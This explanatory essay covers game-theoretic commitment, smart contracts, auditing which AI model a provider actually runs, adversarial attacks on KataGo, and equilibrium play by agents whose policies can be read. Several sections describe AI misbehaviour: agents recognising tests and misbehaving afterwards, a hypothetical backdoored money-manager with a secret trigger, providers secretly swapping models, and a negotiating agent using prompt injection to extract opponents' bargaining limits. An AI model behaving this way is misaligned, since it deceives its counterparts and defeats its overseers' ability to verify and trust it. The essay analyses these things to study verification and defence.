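A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain together. It can store smart contracts, which are programs that can hold money and that run exactly as written. Anyone can use these to make a binding commitment that others can check.

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) shows that giving one player a smart contract has the same effect as making that player the leader. If both players have contracts, the one whose contract comes first can make its behaviour depend on what the other's contract does. In a two-player game, that player can then commit to a response to each of the other's actions, as the row player in the U/D game did by promising to answer L with D.

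*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows how bidders can use such contracts to reduce an auctioneer's revenue. Suppose three bidders, who value a slot at 6, 8 and 10, compete for two identical slots, and winners pay what they bid. Normally bidders 2 and 3 each bid just over 6 and win.

Suppose bidder 3 publishes a contract to bid two tiny units of money if the other two bind themselves to bid one each, and just over 6, as usual, if they don't. If they agree, bidder 3 gets a slot for almost nothing, and the other two have an equal chance of getting the remaining slot. Bidder 2 agrees because it can expect 4 from the lottery and only 2 from the ordinary auction. Bidder 1 agrees too, because it would have earned nothing in the auction.

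Any of the three could do this. The table shows average payoffs, ignoring the tiny bids.

| | Ordinary auction | Bidder 1 leads | Bidder 2 leads | Bidder 3 leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Bidder 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Bidder 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Auctioneer | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every bidder gains from the attack no matter who leads, but the leader gets twice what it would get as a follower, so all three want to publish the first contract. The model rules out a crash like the one in Chicken by putting the contracts in a definite order, but it doesn't explain who goes first.

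The attack fails if the bidders' values are too far apart. If the slots were worth 14 to bidder 2 and 16 to bidder 3, bidder 2 would earn 8 in the ordinary auction and only 7 on average from the lottery, so it would refuse. In larger auctions, the leader can win over a few such bidders by promising them free slots. When values are drawn uniformly at random, Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the conditions for the attack almost always hold in large auctions if bidders outnumber slots by less than about 53%.

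Their results also cover the Ethereum blockchain's system for selling transaction space, though there the attack saves users only the tips they bid on top of a compulsory fee. The analysis assumes that bidders know each other's values, and Landis and Schwartzbach present the attack as a theoretical weakness, not something they observed.

A game is Stackelberg resilient if letting the players use such contracts leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) proves that a game between one buyer and two or more competing vendors isn't resilient either if the buyer discounts later payoffs.

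## Can an AI agent's policy be verified, and can it be kept private?

Anyone can check a smart contract, but most AI agents run on a company's own servers, and a counterpart sees only their replies. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a provider could quietly run a smaller or more compressed model than the one it advertises. To treat such an agent as openly committed, a counterpart would have to check four things.

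| What to check | Ways to check it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The stated model is running | Hardware attestation, cryptographic proofs, audits of replies | The chip maker may be untrustworthy, proofs are costly, and audits miss rare swaps |
| Its instructions and tools are the stated ones | Published prompts, attestation of the whole system | The published prompt may not be the one in use |
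| It will not change | Version records, fingerprints of the weights | These reveal a change but do not prevent it |
| What it will do | Tests and simulation | The agent may recognise tests or contain hidden behaviour |

### Which model is running

One solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded, and the counterpart checks the signature. Xia and colleagues describe these environments as fast, but the counterpart has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the sealed part. Two companies might both accept a third company's chips, but two rival states may not if the manufacturer is based in one of them.

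Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in a manufacturer. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short string that in practice no other set of weights would produce. It then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each reply. The proof shows that the model with that fingerprint produced the reply from the given input, without revealing the weights. Checking a proof takes at most a few seconds, but producing one can take far longer than running the model.

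Xia and colleagues list the speeds that various developers report. A token is a word or part of a word.

| System | Model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 86 tokens a minute |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second |

*DiFR* (2025) estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply with zkLLM would take about 18 days, and called such proofs impractical. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, whereas newer systems prove a whole reply at once. If Attestable's figure is accurate, proofs are already fast enough for ordinary conversation. However, the figure comes from a company blog post that was not peer-reviewed, and Xia and colleagues warn that the figures in their list are not directly comparable because the systems use different hardware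 and offer different levels of security.

A faster kind of proof covers only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider takes a fingerprint of all the intermediate values and then reveals the ones along a path through the network. For a model with 7 billion weights, the fingerprint takes about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The faster proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes versus 183 kilobytes, and it reveals some of the weights.

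Xia and colleagues also mention paying several providers to run the same computation and settling any disagreement between them. This works as long as at least one provider is honest.

### Auditing a model from its replies

A customer who gets neither attestation nor proofs can still study the model's replies. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit to detect providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model.

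1. The auditor sends ordinary prompts and runs its own copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it.
2. Honest providers use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the wording is. These settings shift all the replies together, so the auditor finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch.
3. The auditor counts the replies that still look very unusual. If there are more than honest settings would produce, it flags the provider.

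An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing. The researchers tried it on 26 services they had classed as honest, and it wrongly flagged each of them at most 6.9% of the time. When they replaced one reply in ten with a reply from another model, the audit detected the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

The audit failed completely in one setting, where one reply in ten came from the previous release of the advertised model, running on the developer's own platform. Even with 400 requests, it never detected the substitution. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so customers can't use it on models whose developers keep the weights secret.

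This kind of audit is better at catching a provider that cheats many customers to save money than one that cheats in a few important deals. If a provider swaps the model once in 1,000 replies, an audit of 200 requests has only an 18% chance of receiving a swapped reply. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider might also recognise test questions and answer them with the advertised model.

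### Proving that a random draw was fair

A leader that plays a mixed strategy also has to show that it didn't draw repeatedly and pick the result it preferred. Suppose the row player in the U/D game promises even odds, and its program uses a random number that nobody else sees. It can secretly run the program twice and play U if either run produces U. Each run would come with a valid proof that the right program produced it, but U would come up 75% of the time. If the column player still answered with R, the row player would earn 2.75 instead of 2.5, and the column player 0.25 instead of 0.5.

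The two players can prevent this by producing the random number together.

1. The row player picks a large secret number at random and publishes a fingerprint of it.
2. The column player replies with a random number of its own.
3. The row player must play U if the sum of the two numbers is odd and D if it is even.
4. The column player chooses L or R.
5. The row player reveals its secret number, and the column player checks it against the fingerprint.

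The row player fixed its number before it saw the other number, so it can't redraw. The column player can't predict the action because it doesn't know the secret number when it chooses.

### Instructions, tools and updates

Two agents running on the same model can follow opposite policies if their owners give them different instructions. A counterpart therefore needs to know the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. Some companies publish these prompts. Anthropic began publishing the ones for its Claude apps in 2024, and xAI posted those for its Grok chatbot in 2025.

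A reader can't tell from a published prompt whether it is the one in use. *API-TAIL* reports that even honest providers often add default prompts without documenting them. Because the prompt is part of the model's input, a provider could use a proof of the model's computation to show that each reply came from the published prompt and the customer's message. The proof would not cover the agent's other software, such as the code that searches a database or sends a payment. Attestation could cover that code too, if all of it ran inside the sealed environment.

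All these checks show what is running now, and the provider may change it later. Some companies offer dated versions of a model that are meant to stay the same, but customers have to trust that they do. A fingerprint is more reliable. In *NanoZK* (2026), the customer compares the fingerprint behind each reply with that of the announced model, so any change to the weights would show. The customer can then confirm that it is dealing with the same model as last month, even if the weights stay secret. This makes a record of past behaviour better evidence about future behaviour.

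Fingerprints don't stop a provider from changing its model, but a deposit can make the change unprofitable. In the U/D game, a row player that has promised D gains 1 by switching to U after the column player has chosen R. If the row player leaves a deposit of more than 1 with a neutral party and loses it when a check reveals a switch, the row player has no reason to switch.

The check can be imperfect. Suppose it catches a switch 69% of the time and wrongly reports one 7% of the time, close to some of the figures in *API-TAIL*. Switching then raises the chance of losing the deposit by 62 percentage points, so a deposit of just over 1.61 is enough to deter switching. An honest row player loses 7% of the deposit on average, or about 0.11 a round, and keeps 1.89 of the 2 that a perfectly visible commitment to D would bring.

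### What the weights reveal

Even if every check succeeds, the counterpart only knows which program it faces. Someone who reads the code for tit-for-tat can see in a few lines how it responds to a defection. But a language model consists of billions of numbers, none of which can be read as a rule about when to cooperate. The counterpart can run the model, but each run shows only how it responds to one situation.

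Hidden behaviour may be impossible to find even in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors, proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect by testing it. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. For some training methods, the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. That result covers a narrow family of methods, so it doesn't show that the same is possible in a large language model. It may also be unnecessary to find a backdoor in order to remove it, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 follow-up by Goldwasser and three colleagues on this approach.

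A backdoor would undermine simulation in the trust game. Suppose the firm trains its money manager to be honest unless a message contains a code that only the firm knows. The client can simulate as many deals as it likes and will see only honest behaviour. Once the client has handed over its money, the firm can send the code, and the manager is then free to act dishonestly.

Even without a planted trigger, an agent that recognises tests can pass them and misbehave afterwards, as the coding assistant could. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by copying real use closely. *API-TAIL*, for example, draws some of its prompts from real conversations.

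### Why a widely used model can't hide its policy

Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Anyone with access to a public model can question it as often as they like, and because its copies behave alike, a weakness found in one is a weakness in all of them. A human negotiator's opponents, by contrast, have to learn from the few deals they make with that person.

A player with a copy of its opponent can also learn how the opponent plays while giving up much less payoff. In the U/D game, the row player gave up some payoff while it searched for the column player's switching point. If the column player is a public model, the row player can search on a copy instead and use the result in the first real round. The agent it then meets has no record of the trials.

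Questioning a copy of an agent to predict its behavior works only if the copy has the same instructions and goals as the real agent. The owner can keep those private, along with the agent's memory of earlier deals. The provider can also limit the number of questions a customer may ask, but this doesn't protect a model whose weights are public.

### The attack on KataGo

The clearest example of what an attacker can do with a copy of an agent comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a free program by David Wu, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, and before each move it searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines.

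In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights directly.

1. Their program started with random weights and played many games against KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so it never learned to imitate KataGo.
2. When it planned a move, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
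3. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo. As it began to win, the researchers moved it on to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

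They trained a second attacker against the repaired version of KataGo, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training took. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97% of games. At 10 million visits, which can take KataGo more than an hour a move, the attacker still won 72%.

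The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo only because it has found a weakness in KataGo's policy. Go is a game of pure conflict, so a perfect player would lose nothing by publishing its strategy. KataGo is very good but not perfect, and it had little practice against rings in self-play.

Keeping KataGo's network secret would not have been enough to protect it. Without any further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An expert player on the research team studied the attacker's games, learned to use the ring trick without a computer, and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. Other people have used the trick against Tencent's FineArt, a program whose code is unpublished.

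### Attempts to defend it

In December 2022, Wu began starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions that contained the ring attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning, except against versions that hardly searched. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for KataGo. The first was training on more ring positions, which they tested by attacking later versions of KataGo that had done so. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other. The third was replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

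| Defence | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024) | New ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
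| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | New ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attacker with a 65% win rate against the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 16 times as much. But every defended system still lost far more often than a superhuman player should against opponents that play Go badly, and the gift attack exploited a weakness unrelated to rings.

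Over the nine rounds, each defender learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, and the next attacker usually found a way to beat that defender. Stopping a known attack took little computing power, whereas finding new ones took 18 times as much. Wu explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that there are an enormous number of different ring positions, and that an attacker has little reason to look for others once it finds one that works. A defender therefore sees only a tiny sample of these positions.

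Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, letting the defender keep updating while attackers are trying to learn how to beat it. This would remove the fixed target that all the attacks depended on. But the defender would then be a learning agent, and an opponent that knows its learning rule can plan around that rule.

### A human champion studies KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. He started each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points, and had spent months studying the program, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Reports of the match don't describe a ring attack.

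His preparation helped less in the first game. KataGo played an unusual second move, which Shin said made all his preparation over the past month "useless" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He resigned after 245 moves.

In the second game, the players followed a long standard sequence that settled about a quarter of the board and left KataGo with fewer options. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* credits Shin with steering the game into the sequence, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo started it and Shin followed without a mistake. Shin won the game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

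Shin remarked afterwards that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. A player with a head start can therefore protect the lead without preparing for wild attempts to overturn the game. But three games with a large handicap are weak evidence that studying KataGo made the difference, and Shin wasn't confident that he could repeat the result. The first game also shows that knowing a program's general style isn't always enough to predict its next move.

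### Extracting secrets in negotiations

Language models can reveal more than their general habits, because an opponent can ask them for their instructions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a contest in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents and could test them in advance. All the agents ran on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

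The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in a message so that the model reading it obeys them. The commands made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. Whenever the other agent then offered less than the limit it had revealed, the attacker asked, "how am I supposed to do that?"

Suppose a seller would accept $60 and a buyer would pay $100. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle at about $80. A buyer that learns the seller's limit can hold out for a price just above $60 and save almost $20.

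The attacker did not win the contest, because the ranking also counted the other agents' ratings of the negotiation, which put it in the bottom 4%. Repeat customers might well avoid such an agent, but a buyer who never expects to meet the seller again has less reason to care. The attacker's creator said they worked for a company that sells AI negotiation services, so companies may already be using similar methods.

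The overall winner planned its strategy at length before each negotiation and used technical safeguards to stop the other side from reading the plan. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the top 7% for value claimed. The contest doesn't show how much secrecy contributed to these results, because the winner's instructions also called for unusually thorough preparation. Newer models may also be harder to trick than GPT-4o-mini.

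An owner can reduce the risk by keeping secrets out of the agent's instructions. A seller's agent can't reveal a minimum price that it doesn't know. The owner can put the price in a separate program that only tells the agent whether an offer is acceptable.

This protects a single deal better than it protects a service open to the public. If the same minimum applies to every customer, a buyer can find a minimum between $0 and $100 to within a dollar, without buying anything, by opening seven conversations and asking in each whether the midpoint of the remaining range is acceptable. If the seller draws a new minimum for each customer, the buyer can learn how the minimums vary but not which one applies to its own deal.

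## Should an agent play equilibrium by default when its policy may be read?

Game theorists often recommend equilibrium play as a starting policy for an agent that knows little about the other side. People use that phrase for three different policies: the maximin strategy, a Nash equilibrium strategy and the best open commitment.

Leonardos and Melolidakis find all three ideas in the work of Émile Borel and John von Neumann on zero-sum games in the 1920s. In two-player zero-sum games the three policies are the same, so it doesn't matter which one the phrase refers to. In other games the policies can differ, and so can the effect of letting an opponent read them.

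### Three defaults in one game

This example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, Sabotage, which is always bad for the player who uses it. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one player's payoffs.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other sabotages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Sabotage | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Neither player would sabotage in equilibrium, and if neither sabotages, defecting is always better than cooperating, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Cooperating is the maximin strategy because it always brings at least 3, while defecting can bring 0. The leader's best commitment is to defect three quarters of the time and sabotage otherwise. The other player then expects 3 from either cooperating or defecting, and cooperates if it breaks the tie in the leader's favour.

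| Policy | Against a player who defects | Against a player who cooperates | Against a player who reads it and best-responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: always cooperate | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Nash: always defect | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Best commitment: defect 75%, sabotage 25% | 2.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Two maximin players earn 6 each here, more than the 4 that two Nash players earn. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests ...*, prove that such games exist whenever both players have at least two actions and one has at least three, and that the maximin advantage persists when the payoffs change slightly. The theorem doesn't show how common such games are among real conflicts. In this game, the advantage also depends on neither player reading the other's policy, because the best reply to a player who always cooperates is to defect.

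### What a reader can take in a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, a maximin strategy earns the equilibrium payoff, called the value of the game, even when the opponent reads it. Any other strategy earns less once the opponent has read it. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, call the shortfall the strategy's exploitability. Only a maximin strategy has zero exploitability, so it is the only kind an agent can publish without loss.

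A hidden strategy can earn more than the value of the game if the opponent plays badly. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the opponent plays Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. The equilibrium strategy, playing all three moves with equal probability, earns 0 on average. Always playing Paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, so it earns 0.25 on average. If the opponent reads this policy, it plays Scissors every time and the Paper player earns −1.

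Let q be the probability that the opponent reads the policy. Always playing Paper then earns 0.25(1 − q) − q = 0.25 − 1.25q, which is above 0 only if q is below 20%.

The same calculation works in any zero-sum game. Let G be the amount by which an exploiting strategy beats the maximin strategy when the opponent doesn't read it, and L the amount by which it falls short when the opponent does. Exploiting pays if G(1 − q) is larger than Lq, which means that

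q < G / (G + L).

An agent can't raise this threshold by playing Paper in only a fraction m of rounds and the equilibrium strategy in the rest. Its gain against the original opponent becomes 0.25m, and a reader's best reply, Scissors, wins m per round on average. G and L shrink in the same proportion, so the threshold remains 20%. Below 20%, the agent would do better by always playing Paper, and above 20%, by always playing the equilibrium strategy. The threshold also stays exactly the same in other zero-sum games if the reply that punishes the exploiting strategy is also a best reply to the maximin strategy, as every reply is in rock-paper-scissors.

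Mixing Paper with Rock does help, because Rock breaks even against this opponent and beats the Scissors that a reader would play against Paper. An agent that plays Paper two thirds of the time and Rock one third earns about 0.17 if the opponent doesn't read its policy and loses 0.33 if the opponent does. On average, this mixture beats the equilibrium as long as the chance of facing a reader is below one third.

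| Chance that the opponent reads the policy | Always Paper | Paper two thirds, Rock one third | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.13 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.25 | −0.03 | 0 |

Always playing Paper is the best strategy when the chance that the opponent reads the policy is at most one in nine. The blend of Paper and Rock is best from there to one in three, and playing all three moves with equal odds is best above that.

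Johanson and colleagues call a strategy like the blend a restricted Nash response. It is the best strategy against an opponent that follows a known pattern with a given probability and otherwise plays its best response. They prove that no strategy with the same exploitability earns more against the pattern.

They also show how much an agent can lose by having the wrong model of its opponent, even when nobody reads its policy. They watched seven poker programs play, computed a strategy to exploit each one, and then had each strategy play all seven programs and an eighth that approximates equilibrium play. The strategy computed against a weak program called A60 beat it by 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand. But this strategy lost to every other program, and on average lost 142 across all eight. The near-equilibrium program won only 93 from A60, but it lost to none of the programs and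 averaged 56, far more than any of the exploiting strategies. Restricted Nash responses were much less exploitable than the pure exploiting strategies and gave up little of the gain.

### A published Nash strategy in other games

Outside zero-sum games, a Nash strategy lacks the protection that makes it a safe default in rock-paper-scissors. In the battle of the sexes, a standard example, two people want to spend the evening together, but the row player prefers a concert and the column player prefers a film.

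| | Concert | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Concert | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Film | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both going to the concert is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the film. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses its own favourite two thirds of the time and earns 2/3 on average.

Suppose the row player announces these odds and keeps to them. The column player expects 2/3 from either choice, so it loses nothing by always picking the film. The row player then earns 1/3 on average, half its equilibrium payoff. If the column player picks the concert instead, the row player averages 4/3.

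| Row player's policy | Chance of going to the concert | Payoff if the column player picks the concert | Payoff if the column player picks the film | Payoff once announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Mixed Nash | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 or 4/3 |
| Best commitment | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The row player can determine the column player's choice by slightly changing its own odds. If it chooses the concert 70% of the time, the column player expects 0.7 from the concert and 0.6 from the film, so it goes to the concert and the row player earns 1.4. If the row player commits to the concert, it earns 2. This illustrates the earlier result that a leader can usually do better than in an equilibrium where both players use all their actions. Leonardos and Melolidakis add that the leader can improve on such an equilibrium without leaving the follower worse off. In this game the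 column player also gains, earning 1 instead of 2/3 when the row player commits to the concert.

The mixed Nash strategy is a poor default even if nobody reads it. The row player's maximin strategy, going to the concert a third of the time, guarantees it 2/3, which is also its average payoff in the mixed equilibrium. Pruzhansky (2013), in *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games*, reports that maximin strategies can guarantee the payoff of a completely mixed equilibrium under fairly general conditions. According to Hargreaves Heap and Seven, John Harsanyi defended maximin as the rational choice in games where it yields the same payoff as equilibrium play. Robert Aumann wrote in 1985 that in such cases it is "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies."

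The two equilibria in which neither player randomises give higher payoffs than the maximin strategy, but only if both players pick the same one. If each plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, the row player goes to the concert, the column player goes to the film, and both get 0.

### Does a likely reader favour commitment?

In a zero-sum game, an agent can at best avoid losing anything by having its policy read. In other games, being read can help the agent, because the other side responds to the policy it sees. The more likely the other side is to read the policy, the stronger the case for choosing it as a leader would, with that response in mind.

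The break-even formula also shows how likely a reader must be for commitment to be better. In the U/D game, U is both the Nash and the maximin strategy. Against a column player that doesn't read the policy, playing U and D with equal probability earns the row player 0.5 less than always playing U, because the column player's choice doesn't depend on the policy. A reader responds to U with L, which gives the row player 1, and to the equal mix with R, which gives the row player 2.5. Committing to the equal mix is therefore better if the chance of facing a reader is above 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5), or 25%. Committing to D earns 1 less than U without a reader and 1 more with one, so it is better only if that chance is above 50%.

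In the battle of the sexes, a row player who commits to the concert instead of playing maximin gains 4/3 if the column player looks, but loses 2/3 if the column player doesn't look and goes to the film. Even if a column player who doesn't look always goes to the film, committing is better when the chance of facing one who looks is above one third. Korzhyk and colleagues found that in many security games the best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy, so the agent doesn't have to choose between them.

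None of this works unless the reader also responds sensibly. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) shows the danger with a harsher version of Chicken. Both drivers earn 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver earns −1 and the other earns 1. A driver who commits to going straight earns 1 against an opponent who sees this and swerves, but −10 against one who goes straight regardless. If h is the chance of meeting the second kind of opponent, the commitment earns 1 − 11h on average. Always swerving earns −1, because either kind of opponent would then go straight, so the commitment is better only if h is below about 18%.

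Ganzfried compares two strategies for the game of Chicken: the maximin strategy, which always swerves, and the mixed Nash strategy, which swerves 90% of the time. He assumes that the opponent tries to do as much harm as possible with a set probability and otherwise plays rationally. If that probability is below 10%, the Nash strategy is still sound, and above 10% the driver should always swerve. In a security game with three targets, the defender should play its Nash strategy up to a probability of about 31% and its maximin strategy above about 57%. Between those probabilities, a different strategy is best. He notes that an "irrational" opponent may just value the targets differently or have computed a different equilibrium.

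Equilibrium play can make sense if each side is merely unsure whether the other has read its policy. In *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, Reny and Robson study a game in which each player privately assigns a probability to its opponent having found out its mixed strategy. They show that, apart from special cases, equilibria of this game can come close to any ordinary equilibrium that meets a technical condition. This result doesn't help an agent choose among several equilibria, however.

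### Does hidden exploitation still pay?

Many opponents never inspect an agent's policy, and many play badly. Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, object to judging strategies by exploitability alone, because it measures the worst case without accounting for how likely that case is. An agent that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal odds cannot be exploited, but it only breaks even on average, even against a bad player.

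In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) measured how much an agent can gain by adapting. They used 43 programs from two competitions held in the early 2000s, and each match lasted 1,000 rounds. The programs could see the record of the match but not each other's code.

| Strategy | Average score per match | Worst average loss to any program |
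|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, which adapts to its opponent | 288 | 4 |
| A learning agent trained against all 43 programs | 258 | 11 |
| Equal odds | 0 | 9, from chance |
| Always Paper | −613 | 999 |

Greenberg adapted so well that hardly any other program could beat it, but part of its score came from weak programs that the organisers had deliberately included, such as one that always plays Rock. The worst loss also understates its risk. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new agents to beat each program, those agents won an average of 420 points per match, compared with 316 for the best opponent among the 43.

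None of these opponents could read code. A reader that could predict every move of an adaptive program would win all 1,000 rounds. With a gain of 0.288 and a loss of 1 per round, the formula then gives a threshold of about 22%. An agent that runs on a widely used model may well face readers more often than that, since opponents can study copies of the model.

Hiding the code doesn't completely hide the policy, either. Lanctot and colleagues trained neural networks to predict each program's next move from the last 20 rounds. For the programs people had entered in the competitions, the networks were right between 48% and 94% of the time. They would be right only 33% of the time against a program that chose its moves with equal odds.

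But an agent that plays many rounds can limit its losses to a reader. Suppose it plays Paper against the opponent who favours Rock, and switches to equal odds for good if it ever falls 20 points behind. Over 1,000 rounds it expects to win about 250 points, and bad luck alone will almost never trigger the switch. A reader can win at most 20 points, even if it knows the rule. Here, exploiting has a higher expected score than equal odds as long as the chance of facing a reader is below 250 / (250 + 20), or about 93%. Ganzfried cites earlier work showing that methods which adjust their risk during play can guarantee safety in repeated zero-sum games.

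The 20% threshold is therefore right for a single round, or for an agent that can't tell it is losing. A firm whose negotiating agent makes one large deal can't stop after a few bad rounds, so it has much more reason to play safe.

### Are equilibria too hard to find?

An agent can play an equilibrium by default only if it can find one. According to Conitzer, nobody knows a fast method for finding even a single Nash equilibrium in every two-player game. The problem is PPAD-complete, which computer scientists treat as strong evidence that no such method exists, and finding an exact equilibrium is harder still with three or more players. The other two defaults, the maximin strategy and the best commitment, are easier to find in two-player games because linear programming computes both quickly. The maximin strategy also requires less information. Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that a player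 can work it out from its own payoffs, whereas equilibrium reasoning also requires the other player's. Finding the best commitment requires both players' payoffs too.

An approximate equilibrium may be good enough against opponents who don't look for its flaws. The poker program that lost to none of its opponents came from a simplified game with about 6 billion positions, while the full game has roughly 10^18. But an opponent with a copy of the policy can search for flaws, as KataGo's attackers did, so the difficulty of computing an equilibrium matters more when others can read the policy.

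Choosing among equilibria can be harder than finding one. If two players each earn 1 for going to the same one of ten meeting places, and nothing otherwise, the game has 1,023 equilibria, one for each non-empty set of places from which both players choose with equal probability. Two players who pick different equilibria may never meet, while a maximin player, who picks one of the ten places at random, has a one in ten chance of meeting the other player wherever they go.

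In this game, if one player publishes where it will go, the other reads this and goes there too, so both earn 1. In the battle of the sexes, publication also determines which equilibrium the players reach, although the column player would rather have been the one to publish.

With several followers, publishing a policy determines less of the outcome, because the followers still have to coordinate among themselves. The agent could play maximin instead, but that means planning for opponents who all want to do harm, which is usually far too pessimistic. Ganzfried offers a compromise in which the agent picks a probability that each other player is hostile and assumes that the player otherwise best-responds. Such a strategy always exists, but finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, so the approach is more useful to an agent concerned about safety than to one short of computing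 power.
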